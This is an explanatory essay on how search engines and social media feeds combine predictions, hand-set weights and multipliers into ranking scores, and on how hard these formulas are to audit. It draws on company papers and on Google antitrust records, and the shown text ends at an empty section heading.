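# How search and feed ranking formulas came to combine thousands of signals, and whether anyone could audit them

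## How a ranking score is put together

A ranking system is software that puts search results, posts or videos in order before a person sees them. A search engine needs one because a query can match millions of pages. A social media feed needs one because people follow more than they can read. Facebook had to score over 1,000 posts per user per day on average, according to Meta's *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*. Ranking systems usually give each item a single number, the score, and show items from the highest score down.

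The score combines predictions about what the viewer will do, the value the company places on each action, and penalties for material the company would rather not spread. This rule is a composite objective, meaning that it merges several goals into one quantity for the system to maximise. Companies keep many of the details private, but the outline is public. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same basic structure at Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok.

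### The stages, in the order in which they act

The system first gathers candidates. Facebook's are mainly posts made by friends, Pages and groups since the person's last login, plus older posts that the person never saw and some that have since started a conversation among friends. Feeds that recommend strangers' posts choose from far more. Twitter said in the engineering post accompanying its 2023 code release that it picked about 1,500 posts per request from hundreds of millions. Automated moderation also removes some items, often before ranking begins.

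Running a large model on every candidate takes too much computing time, so many systems first filter the candidates with a smaller model. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) describes a lightweight ranker that narrows thousands of candidates for the Explore page to the best 100, which then go to the heavy model. Engineers train the light model to predict which items the heavy one would rank near the top. If it wrongly filters out a post, that post never gets a final score, so studying the final formula won't explain why it is missing.

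The system then computes signals for the remaining candidates. A signal is a measured or predicted property of an item, user or query that enters the ranking score. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists dozens of signals, including the number of comments on a post, how many seconds a person spent on status updates in the past 14 days, and how often that person scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week. Search engines also compute signals about the query and the page. Court records and leaked documentation have revealed some of Google's.

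Signals feed prediction models, which are usually neural networks. Engineers train them on records of past behaviour to estimate the probability that a given viewer will like a given post, comment on it, share it and so on. Training adjusts a very large number of values inside the network, called learned parameters, which are set from the data rather than chosen by a person. Some predictions concern something other than the viewer's next action. Meta's *Ranking and Content* mentions predictions of whether friends would comment if the viewer shared the post, and of whether the post is problematic and should reach fewer people.

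At this point every post has a list of probabilities, but the posts can't yet be ranked. One may be more likely to get a like and another more likely to get a share, so comparing them requires someone to decide what a like and a share are worth. These decisions are expressed as value weights, numbers chosen by people that set how much each predicted action counts in the final score. Combining the predictions is simple but influential. *UniRec* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, points out that this step, rather than the prediction model, makes the final selection at each stage.

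Boosts and demotions are multipliers that raise or lower an item's score after the sum is computed. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that multiplies each candidate notification's relevance score by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks for each way the notification repeats a recent one. If engineers set the penalty at 0.5 for a repeated author and 0.2 for a repeated product type, a notification that repeats both keeps 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of its score.

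The last stage re-orders the list for variety. Facebook's main scoring pass treats each post independently, which could put several videos in a row at the top, so a final pass separates them. Instagram Explore can apply a rule against consecutive items from one author. Some companies order the stages differently, and the stages can overlap. Instagram's notification penalty, for example, is a demotion meant to increase variety. X (formerly Twitter) lowers the scores of repeated authors before sorting the posts and screens for spam and violence after sorting, according to its May 2026 description of its feed code.

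### The general formula

Put together, the scoring stages amount to this:

score(u, i) = [w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, i)] × m₁(u, i) × … × mᵣ(u, i)

Here u is the user together with the context of the request (in search, this includes the query), and i is the item. The system predicts how likely the user is to take each of n actions on the item. The predicted probability of action 1 is p₁(u, i), and w₁ is the value weight for that action. Weights are negative for actions that signal displeasure, such as hiding a post. The m terms are the r multipliers for boosts and demotions. A multiplier of 1 leaves the score unchanged, a larger one boosts the item, and one between 0 and 1 demotes it.

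Real systems depart from the formula in places. Some add a penalty for low-quality content inside the brackets instead of multiplying by it afterwards. Facebook's published version lets the weights differ from person to person, since some people express themselves more through likes than comments. *Better Late Than Never* (2024), a paper on correcting recommendations, gives an industry version in which each multiplier has an exponent that controls its strength.

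Multipliers also have the opposite of their intended effect when the score is negative. Halving a score of −0.4 gives −0.2, which moves the post up. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read X's August 2026 code with the help of AI, X avoids this by compressing negative scores into a narrow band just above zero before making the other adjustments.

### Two posts and three actions

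An invented example shows how the parts interact. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph. The model gives this viewer a 20% chance of liking it, a 2% chance of commenting and a 1% chance of hiding it. Post B is a quarrel about a local parking scheme, with an 8% chance of a like, 6% of a comment and 2% of a hide. The company values a like at 1, a comment at 2 and a hide at −5. (Facebook's real point values came out in leaked internal documents.)

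Post A scores 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.02 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.19. Post B scores 1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.06 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, so Post A, the photograph, comes first. To encourage more conversation, the company then raises only the comment weight, to 10. Later it adds a demotion of 0.5 for a category of posts that includes B.

| Rule in force | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment weight 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | A |
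| Comment weight 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 | B |
| Comment weight 10, B multiplied by 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.29 | A |

A loses the top spot once the comment weight passes 4.25 and regains it after the demotion. Someone who watched only the feed would see A on top at the start and at the end, although the company had changed the rule twice in between.

The size of a multiplier is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on how close the competing posts' scores are. Multiplying B's score by 0.7 would have left it in first place with 0.41, while any multiplier below about 0.60 would put it second. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that it would be wrong to conclude that the posts' reach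 grew by the same factor.

A value weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A comment weight of 10 therefore does not make one actual comment equal to ten actual likes. The largest weight also does not necessarily have the largest effect on the score. In the first version of the example, a hide has the largest weight but takes only 0.05 off post A's score, while likes add 0.20, because this viewer will probably not hide the photograph.

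The same weights can produce different orders at different stages of one system. Kong and colleagues took a ranking rule with weights of 1.5 for a click, 2.0 for a like and 3.0 for a long view, and looked for the weights that would best reproduce its order at an earlier stage, which uses less computation. Over 10,000 sampled requests, the best-matching weights differed from the original ones. The earlier stage has a different pool of candidates and cruder predictions, so the same formula sorts them differently. Understanding the rule therefore requires knowing the predictions as well as the weights that multiply them.

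### What "thousands of factors" can mean

Twitter's 2023 ranking model took in thousands of signals and used about 48 million learned parameters to produce ten probabilities. Twitter then applied a value weight, chosen by people, to each one. "Thousands of factors" is a fair description of the signals, but there were far more learned parameters and far fewer weights chosen by people.

A company can discard nearly all of its hand-built signals and still depend on weights that people chose. In its May 2026 description, X reported that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning signals that engineers design one at a time, and that a large model now learns relevance from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. The same description lists fifteen predicted actions, each with its own weight.

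People also set numbers other than the value weights. Instagram's engineers wrote of "literally hundreds of tunable parameters" in Explore, including how many items to fetch from each source and how many to rank. Numbers like these don't determine how much a like counts, but they can all change what appears on the screen.

Some ranking systems now also learn weights that engineers used to choose. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest in which a model picks two of the value weights for each request. Engineers chose seven permitted values for each weight, which makes 49 combinations, and defined the reward the model is trained to maximize. Kuaishou's system goes further and replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. People can still set priorities during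 training, because the training formula has a weight for each predicted action, but an outsider who inspected the final scoring step would no longer find a short list of weights.

### How companies choose the weights

Meta says it surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful and takes the answers into account. Companies also rely heavily on A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users a changed version, say with a higher comment weight, and compare their behaviour with that of everyone else. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is the effect of the change.

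Such tests can detect very small effects. When Kuaishou replaced its combining step, a nine-week test showed 0.675% more total watch time and 0.189% more active users. But the tests are slow. Zhou and colleagues write that a change of weights often takes weeks to months from idea to launch, and that there is no "correct" setting to aim for because the effects show only in what users do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of possible combinations as another drawback of tuning by hand. Ten weights with two settings each allow 1,024 combinations.

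An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything engineers changed. If they altered five weights at once, the test can't show how much each one contributed. Partly for this reason, Pinterest's engineers let their model control only two weights, even though they could experiment on live users. They wrote that moving many weights together makes the effects "harder to attribute and govern".

### Four senses of auditing

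Auditing a ranking score could mean reading the rule that produces it, predicting the rule's output, tracing an effect to one part of the rule, or judging whether the rule serves its stated goal. An auditor who can do one of these may not be able to do the next.

Reading the rule means obtaining its weights, multipliers and stages, which in the example would show that a comment counts for 10. Source code alone may not be enough. Twitter had to publish its weights separately in 2023 because, as Narayanan explained, the company adjusted them often and stored them outside the code.

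Predicting which post in a given set will rank first for a particular viewer requires the trained models and the viewer's data. Twitter released neither in 2023, on privacy grounds. In August 2026, X's head of product told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of its systems themselves, including the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. To reproduce a real person's feed, they would still need that person's history and the pool of candidate posts at that moment.

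Attribution means showing which part of the objective caused an observed pattern. Post A ranks above post B in the first and last rows of the table, but for different reasons, which can be told apart only by comparing the result with what another rule would have produced. Platforms make that comparison by running A/B tests on their own users. Narayanan thought only Twitter could know how much extra reach its subscribers gained, and only if it had run such a test.

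Checking whether the rule meets its stated goal requires evidence from outside the formula, because the formula's only measure of success is the score itself. Meta describes Facebook's goal as long-term value for the people who use it, but a complete record of the weights would not show whether the viewer in the example was better off with the photograph or the quarrel. Kuaishou's engineers describe how the score and the goal can diverge in practice. Longer videos collect more watch time simply because they are long, so a system rewarded for watch time can raise its score by promoting long videos as a group, without getting any better at predicting which of them people prefer.

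## What companies published about their own formulas, and why factors pile up

When Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, employees adjusted the ranking by hand. Chris Cox, later the company's vice-president of product, recalled "turning knobs", a little up for photos and a little down for platform stories. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* (August 2013) reports that much of the guidance came from angry emails. Facebook has since published several descriptions of the system that replaced this manual tuning, and the numbers in them are counts of different things.

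### EdgeRank

The replacement was EdgeRank, which Facebook adopted as business Pages, launched in November 2007, crowded the feed. Facebook called anything that could appear in the feed an object, and any interaction with it, such as a comment, like or tag, an edge, as MarketingSherpa's *Social Media Marketing* explained. An object's score was a sum over its edges:

EdgeRank = Σ (affinity × weight × time decay)

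Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who created the edge. The weight set how much that kind of interaction counted, and the decay term shrank as the edge aged. To use invented numbers, suppose a close friend (affinity 0.8) commented on a photograph (weight 4) yesterday (decay 0.5). That edge adds 0.8 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.6 to the photograph's score. A new like from an acquaintance adds 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.27.

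Facebook released this formula without the weights, so outsiders had to guess them. The Next Web (2011) repeated guesses from The Daily Beast's 2010 test of the feed. The formula was probably out of date by the time The Next Web explained it in May 2011, because MarTech's account implies that Facebook had stopped using the word EdgeRank internally a few months earlier.

### What the large numbers count

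In 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, told MarTech that there were as many as "100,000 individual weights in the model that produces News Feed". These were almost certainly learned parameters, since Facebook had moved to machine learning and no team could choose 100,000 numbers by hand. In the earlier EdgeRank formula, "weight" had instead meant a value that people gave to a kind of interaction.

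The calculation had changed too. EdgeRank added up past interactions, while the system Backstrom described estimated how likely the viewer was to like each story and how likely they were to hide it, then calculated whether showing it was a net positive.

A 2016 press summary, the Benton Institute's *Facebook Feeds Rely on Data, Human Touch*, reported that the feed combed through "roughly 100,000 signals". A Slate article from the same year put the number of variables in the hundreds, according to a summary by getAbstract. The two figures can't both count inputs to the same system, and the larger one appears to be Backstrom's earlier count of weights, reported as a count of signals.

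The figure of more than 10,000 comes from The Washington Post's reporting on leaked documents. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises that reporting and refers to "variables" used to rank posts, which most naturally means signals. Facebook's own wording, quoted in *Changes to News Feed in 2021* (2021), was the vaguer "thousands of unique signals". The fall from 100,000 to 10,000 is therefore no evidence that the system shrank. The models YouTube described in 2016 had about one billion parameters, also learned, according to PyImageSearch (2023).

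Meta's 2021 engineering post distinguishes the thousands of signals from the weighted sum that combines the models' predictions. The engineers chose a sum "for simplicity and tractability". A sum also has the advantage that the comment weight hardly affects the feed of someone who almost never comments, because their predicted probability of commenting is close to zero.

The post gave no values for the weights. When Facebook published a list of its demotions in September 2021, it also did not explain how they combined with the rest of the score. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* asked whether a debunked but highly engaging post would still rank low, which the list did not make clear.

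### Hand-set weights at YouTube and Pinterest

YouTube's engineers faced the same problem of merging predictions. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker with several competing objectives. One neural network makes all the predictions. It contains smaller networks, called experts, that the predictions share, and a gate for each prediction sets how much weight each expert gets. Sharing the experts saves computation and lets the model use what it learns about common actions to predict rare ones.

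The engineers also had to correct for selection bias. The training data comes from videos that an earlier version of the system chose to show, so a click partly reflects where the video appeared. Clicks, ratings and comments each only partly show how much a viewer values a video, and the system combines its estimates, using weights set by people, into what *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* calls "a final utility score". Zhou and colleagues at Pinterest cite YouTube's ranker as an example of the common practice of tuning such weights by hand.

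Pinterest reported that its home feed formula gave a weight of 91.6 to the prediction that a user would save an image and 9.1 to the prediction that the user would go on to view related images. Together, these two terms made up almost 90% of the final score. With the weight on saves fixed, raising the other weight from 1 to 30 increased that term's share of the score from under 1% to nearly 50%.

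### How factors accumulate

Companies want a ranking to serve more than one goal. In *Recommendation Power*, a law and economics paper, Franck and Peitz (2026) take independent advice to the user as their benchmark and list fifteen other objectives that could pull a ranking away from it. Some are directly commercial, such as selling sponsored positions, promoting the platform's own offers or creating space for advertisements. Others are strategic, such as keeping users engaged or making them dependent on the company's other services. The list also includes public welfare and protecting the platform's integrity and safety. These are possible motives, and the list doesn't show that any particular company acts on them, but it helps explain why companies add so much to one formula. Yang and colleagues describe how, even within advertising, Pinterest's score must balance value for the platform,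 advertisers and users.

Companies typically add a factor in response to a fault in the ranking. Around 2016 Facebook's data scientists knew that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding of stories, according to a passage from Slate reproduced on the blog knight76. Some of these users hid almost every story they saw, including ones they had liked, to mark it as read. The ranking system treated everyone's hides alike, so these "superhiders" distorted the data it relied on.

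The obvious fix is to identify people who hide stories unusually often and give their hides less weight. That requires a new signal (how often a person hides stories), a threshold for calling someone a superhider, and a discount. Each is reasonable, but later engineers must know about all three. If Facebook redesigned the hide button, the old threshold might pick out the wrong people.

Many faults come from outside the company. In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, Lada, Wang and Yan name clickbait and misinformation as new problems for which Facebook had to find new solutions. Users also complain of other faults. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), Facebook announced tests of further kinds of direct feedback while keeping engagement as "one of many types of signals".

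The team then A/B tests the change on a handful of metrics and launches it if they improve, or if the fault shrinks and the metrics don't get worse. Nobody has to show that the whole formula remains understandable. Removing an old factor also takes an experiment, with some risk of a loss, and the best likely result is no visible change. Backstrom told MarTech in 2013 that the algorithm "only ever gets more complicated".

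### Entanglement and correction cascades

Engineers at Google called this kind of buildup technical debt, meaning the future work that a team takes on when it chooses a quick solution now. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that systems which learn from data incur it in ways that ordinary code does not. Their evidence is experience with live systems, so they describe how the problems arise but do not measure how common they are.

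The central problem is entanglement. A model learns to use each signal in combination with all the others, so changing, adding or removing one can change the importance of the rest. Altering a training setting can do the same. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a network like YouTube's, where predictions share experts, the outputs are entangled too, so training the network to predict one action better can alter its predictions of another.

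Correction cascades make the problem worse. A team has a model that almost does what it needs, so it trains a small second model to correct the first. Another team later trains a third to correct the second. Suppose the first model predicts a 12% chance of a comment on videos when the true rate is 10%, and the second learns to subtract two points. If engineers then fix the first model, the combined prediction falls from an accurate 10% to 8% until someone retrains the second. Sculley and colleagues warn that a cascade can reach a deadlock in which improving any one part harms the whole system.

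Useless signals also accumulate. Newer signals can make an old one redundant without anyone noticing. A team on a deadline may add a whole group of signals because the group helps, although some members contribute nothing, or may accept a complicated signal for a tiny gain in accuracy. These signals can later cause the model to fail. Sculley and colleagues imagine a company that changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and new numbers in its model. A year later someone stops filling in the old numbers, and the model fails on every product for which it still relied on them.

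Sculley and colleagues recommend retraining the model without each signal in turn to find the ones it doesn't need. But when two signals carry the same information, removing either one does no harm, so both look useless even though removing both would make the model less accurate. Engineers therefore have to delete one, retrain and test again, which is slow with thousands of signals. The researchers also urge teams to reward deleting signals as much as improving accuracy, which suggests that teams don't already do so.

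### What single tests miss

Two ranking changes can each pass a test and still have a combined effect that neither test revealed. Suppose a local newspaper's report scores 0.50 and competes with a post that scores 0.30. One team multiplies the scores of posts with sensational headlines by 0.7, and another does the same for posts from little-known websites. The newspaper's report meets both descriptions. Either change alone would lower its score to 0.35 and leave it in first place, but together they lower it to 0.245, and it drops to second.

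If the teams test at the same time, each against the old formula, neither sees the drop. If one team tests after the other has launched, its test does show the drop, but all of it appears to come from the later demotion, whichever of the two that is.

Separating the effects takes four groups of users: one with both changes, one with each change alone and one with neither. If y is the average result in a group, then

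interaction = y(both) − y(first only) − y(second only) + y(neither)

An interaction of zero means that the two effects add up. With four equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect of one change, so measuring the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many users. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, and each pair would need a test of this size.

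Slow effects are also hard to detect. Pinterest's live tests of its new system ran for two weeks, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system optimises immediate responses and doesn't explicitly capture future engagement or whether people keep using the site. A ranking model also influences its own future training data, since people can respond only to what it shows them. Sculley and colleagues note that such feedback loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually. Some loops involve changes in what publishers write. Publishers have little reason to write differently if 1% of viewers see a changed ranking, but they may do so once everyone sees it.

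A good test result can also become outdated. Pinterest often updates its prediction models but leaves the value weights unchanged for long periods. If a new model gives higher probabilities for saves, the same weight of 91.6 makes saves count for more than they did when engineers tested it.

### Measurement, pruning and retuning

Still, companies test changes before launching them. In August 2013, Facebook discussed a change that would show a person's posts in chronological order regardless of their individual scores. Backstrom said it had reduced engagement in testing and would be reworked, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. If every launch has to pass such a test, engineers may be able to improve a system that no one fully understands. The tests catch many bad additions, but only when the harm shows up in outcomes the company measures, and they don't explain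 how the whole system works.

Companies can also reverse this accumulation by removing factors. In December 2021 Facebook dropped a signal for transparent authorship in news because it "did not have a significant effect on the news ecosystem". X said in 2026 that it had removed every hand-engineered signal, which would be a far larger cut. It's unclear how often companies remove factors, because none has published a full count of those it has added and removed.

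Facebook also adjusted existing factors. In 2021 it put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content, according to a press article in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021). Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. The change addressed a known fault but made the formula longer, because the system now had to classify a post as political or not before weighting its predicted comments and shares.

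### Tuning several numbers together

Facebook also had a method for adjusting several settings at once, and had used it for dozens of optimisations. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), who described the method in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, wrote that interactions often make it impossible to know in advance how to set a system's parameters, and that many systems run on constants people chose with little tuning.

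The method, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results of past A/B tests to decide which settings to try next. It fits a statistical model that estimates the result at every untested setting, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It then picks the setting with the highest expected improvement. For a metric that the company wants to raise, this is

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)]

where x is a combination of settings, f(x) is its unknown true result and f* is the best result so far. The maximum counts a worse result as zero, because the company can always keep what it has. A setting can therefore be worth trying either because its estimate is high or because it is uncertain enough to turn out well. A/B tests are noisy, so even f* is uncertain. Letham and colleagues handled this by averaging the expected improvement over the plausible true results of all earlier tests. They counted any setting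 that broke a required limit as no improvement.

They tried the method on six parameters of an indexer, the component that collects items and passes them to a ranking model. Indexer parameters include how many items to retrieve at each stage and how to value different kinds of item. The engineers wanted to raise one metric without letting a second fall below a limit, but the two tended to move in opposite directions. They first tested 31 combinations spread across the possible settings, then used the method to choose three more. One of those three met the limit and beat both the existing settings and all 31 earlier combinations.

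Testing just three values of each parameter in every combination would have taken 729 configurations instead of 34. The method finds good settings but doesn't show why they are good. Facebook's engineers still had to decide which metric to raise and where to set the limit. Letham and colleagues write that teams often prefer to pick the winning configuration themselves, because the choice can have lasting effects and the metrics conflict.

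### Replacing hand-set weights with learned ones

Pinterest's 2026 system chooses weights for each request, but managers still control one number, α, between 0 and 1, which sets the importance of views of related images relative to saves. Zhou and colleagues used past data to predict the effect of several values of α, then tested three of them on live users.

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related views, predicted | Related views, live |
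|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions ranked the three settings in the right order, and the paper reports correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and live results. With only three points, these correlations are little guide to the size of the effects. At α = 0.24, related views rose by about a quarter of the predicted amount. When the engineers set α separately for different groups of users, one setting that was predicted to raise saves among the least active group by 3.12% lowered them by 1.42%. Pinterest's engineers can see the weights, the models and the data, but they still need a live test to learn what a new setting does.

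Learned weights are also harder to summarise. The system's average weight for related views was 11.83, compared with the old fixed value of 9.1. To check whether the averages explained the gains, the engineers applied them to every request. Saves fell by 0.24%, whereas they rose by 0.12% when the system set weights separately for each request. An outsider who obtained only the averages would have a poor description of the ranking.

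Kuaishou had moved from a hand-designed formula to a neural network by 2025. In *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that formulas take little compute and are easy to adjust and interpret. But formulas don't easily account for differences between people. New users, for instance, were more than twice as likely as the most active ones to express satisfaction by following an account.

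Their network processes all the candidate videos for a request together, so a video's score depends partly on the other candidates. With the earlier formula, an auditor who had the right predictions could calculate one item's score without considering the other items.

Training such a network requires examples of better and worse choices, but there is no direct record of viewers' satisfaction. He and colleagues ranked the evidence themselves, placing several positive actions on a video above a single one, and a single one above none. They also trained the network to match the order given by each separate prediction, such as expected watch time. An automatic rule compares the current model with the previous version and gives more weight to any of these goals on which the model has become worse.

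In live use, the system raised total time in the app by 1.39%. The engineers also reported that models that had improved both watch time and interactions in offline tests increased watch time when live, but interactions fell. They developed a new offline measure, interactions per unit of time, to reduce the mismatch.

By July 2026 this approach had become the main direction of research in industrial short-video recommendation, according to *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026). The paper also identifies a shared bias in the new systems, which learn from behaviour such as likes and watch time, an imperfect measure of satisfaction. One earlier system, EASQ, added answers from user questionnaires. *Uncertainty as Remedy* keeps the behavioural data and weights each pair of videos in training according to how uncertain the model is about it.

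## Court records and leaked documentation on Google Search

Much of what outsiders know about how Google ranks web pages comes from an antitrust case. The U.S. Department of Justice and a group of states sued the company in October 2020, and in August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. When the court was choosing remedies, the plaintiffs wanted Google to share search data with its rivals. Google opposed this, and the computer scientist James Allan was its expert witness on search technology.

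In early 2025 Allan held calls with two Google engineers. Pandu Nayak is Google's vice-president of search, and Hyung-Jin Kim spent years developing ranking signals and started the company's page quality team. Notes of both calls are now public as the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

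Google's outside lawyers and staff from the consultancy Cornerstone joined both calls, and one of Google's in-house lawyers joined Kim's. The notes are summaries, not transcripts, and redactions hide many names and numbers. Google had an interest in presenting its signals as the product of long, skilled work that a rival could copy cheaply, so the notes are better evidence of how the system works than of how easily someone could copy it. Nayak had described some of the same structure under oath in 2023, and the court later cited the notes of Kim's call in its ruling.

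### Curves and thresholds

Kim told Allan that almost every signal was "hand-crafted", apart from two machine-learned ones called RankBrain and DeepRank. Engineers look at data, choose a curve such as a sigmoid, and work out which threshold to use. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any measurement into a number between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

Here x is the measurement, t is the threshold at which the curve reaches 0.5, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, x is the number of websites linking to a page, t is 50 and k is 0.1. A page with 20 links gets 0.05, one with 80 gets 0.95 and one with 500 gets almost 1. The last 420 links add very little, which limits what a site can gain by buying them. If engineers raise the threshold to 80, the page with 80 links drops from 0.95 to 0.50.

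In the extreme case, Kim said, someone looks at the data and picks the midpoint by eye. For most signals, engineers run a regression, a statistical method that finds the best-fitting curve, on data that includes the content and structure of pages, users' clicks and labels from human raters.

Data therefore determines most of the thresholds in "hand-crafted" signals, as it does the parameters of a neural network. But each curve has only a few numbers, so an engineer can plot it, read it and change it. A hundred curves with two numbers each would have 200 in total, compared with 48 million in Twitter's 2023 model.

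Kim said Google worked this way so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Engineers can also change how a signal treats unusual cases, for example after criticism in the press. Nayak recalled reports that a Holocaust denier's page was the top result for the query "did the Holocaust occur", after which Google changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. Kim said Microsoft's search engine, Bing, instead relied on complex machine learning that was hard to repair. As a competitor's opinion, this is weak evidence about Bing, but it explains what Google was trying to avoid.

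### From raw signals to a final score

Google first looks up the words of a query in its index and retrieves tens of thousands of pages. It uses signals to narrow these to a few hundred, then adjusts their scores with machine-learned systems, according to Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, a summary of the 2023 testimony. Kim named topicality, quality and Navboost as the three main groups of signals behind the final score.

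Topicality measures how relevant a page is to the query. It combines at least three signals, which Google calls ABC. Anchors (A) are links from other pages, body (B) is the words on the page itself, and clicks (C) reflect how long people stayed on the page before returning to the search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) pointed out that Google had denied for years that such returns mattered, a claim the court exhibits contradict.

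The quality score, Q*, measures how trustworthy a page is. It depends mainly on the site and is largely the same across queries, but a query can alter it. If someone seems to want narrow technical information, the system may score a specialised site higher than a good general one. PageRank, the link-based measure that set Google apart in its early years, is now one input to this score.

Kim started the quality team about 17 years before the call, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic. One of Google's signals, based partly on how many other pages linked to a page, didn't work on these sites, so engineers developed new ones. Like Facebook's feed formula, the quality score grew through additions meant to fix particular faults.

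Navboost counts how often people clicked on each page after each query. It covers the past 13 months and keeps separate counts by location and type of device. According to Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*, former Google engineer Eric Lehman testified that Navboost was "just a giant table" and not a machine-learning system. Clicks also form part of topicality, so outsiders can't tell from this outline how much clicks count in total.

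Google also has re-rankers, called twiddlers, which reorder results that the system has already selected. They run near the end of the process, like the re-ordering passes in social media feeds. A separate system, Tangram, applies a common method to the other elements on the page, such as information panels and images.

### A sum of logarithms

According to the notes of Nayak's call, each top-level signal is a linear combination of the logarithms of raw signals. In symbols:

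T = a₁·log x₁ + a₂·log x₂ + … + aₙ·log xₙ

Each x is a raw signal, and each a is a coefficient that sets how much that signal counts. The coefficients are similar to the value weights in a social media feed, but they apply to properties of pages instead of predicted actions. The real coefficients are not public, so the example below uses invented ones. Its logarithms are base 10, so log 10 is 1 and log 100 is 2.

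| | Anchors | Body | Clicks | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Page A, raw signal | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | |
| Page A, contribution | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Page B, raw signal | 10 | 100 | 10 | |
| Page B, contribution | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Page A comes first. With logarithms, the ratio between two values matters and the absolute difference does not. Doubling the click signal adds 0.06 to the score whether it rises from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Page B would have to multiply its click signal by ten to draw level. (A page with no clicks at all would need some minimum value, because zero has no logarithm.)

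Adding weighted logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values, each raised to the power of its coefficient. Page A's score corresponds to 100^0.3 × 10^0.5 × 1,000^0.2, or about 50, and page B's to about 32. The rule is therefore closer to multiplying signals raised to powers than to Facebook's and Pinterest's weighted sums of predicted actions.

Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, so raising a signal always pushes the result in the same direction. This makes faults easier to trace. If a poor page ranks too high, engineers can look for a signal that is too large without checking whether a smaller value would have ranked the page even higher.

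### The debugging screen

During the call, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugging window. It showed how the system had interpreted the query, for instance by rewriting "umass" as University of Massachusetts. A table listed the ten results, with a score for each top-level signal and a total called "Final IR" (for information retrieval). Nayak could also choose any two results and compare them signal by signal.

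In the example above, a similar breakdown of topicality would show page A ahead by 0.3 on anchors and 0.4 on clicks, and behind by 0.5 on body text. This is the simplest form of attribution, and it would let an engineer see at once why A came first for this query.

The screen can't show where the numbers came from. Page A's click signal may be high partly because Google ranked the page highly in the past, the same bias that YouTube's engineers had to correct for. Nayak described an early signal that divided a link's clicks by the number of times Google had shown it. Engineers found that a link's position in the results distorted this ratio, and one of them developed a version that corrected for this. Navboost has a related limit, because a page can collect clicks only after the system has retrieved and shown it.

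People inside Google also have trouble answering some simple questions about the whole system. In Nayak's call, the number of signals that user data affects was described as "difficult to quantify". Allan later testified that user data affects many of the ranking signals, but that he wasn't sure how many. One raw signal can feed several others, so the count depends on how far engineers trace each connection.

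The total number of signals is also unclear. Google used to speak of more than 200. Around 2010 the figure grew to 10,000, because Matt Cutts, then a Google engineer, said that many of these signals had more than 50 variations. Nayak testified in 2023 to "maybe over a hundred", and the 2025 notes give over 100 raw signals. Google may have dropped some signals, since Nayak said it retires them when they perform poorly or a better one replaces them. But counting variations separately can turn 200 into 10,000, so these figures, like Facebook's, can't show whether the system grew or shrank.

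### Checking the ranking against human ratings

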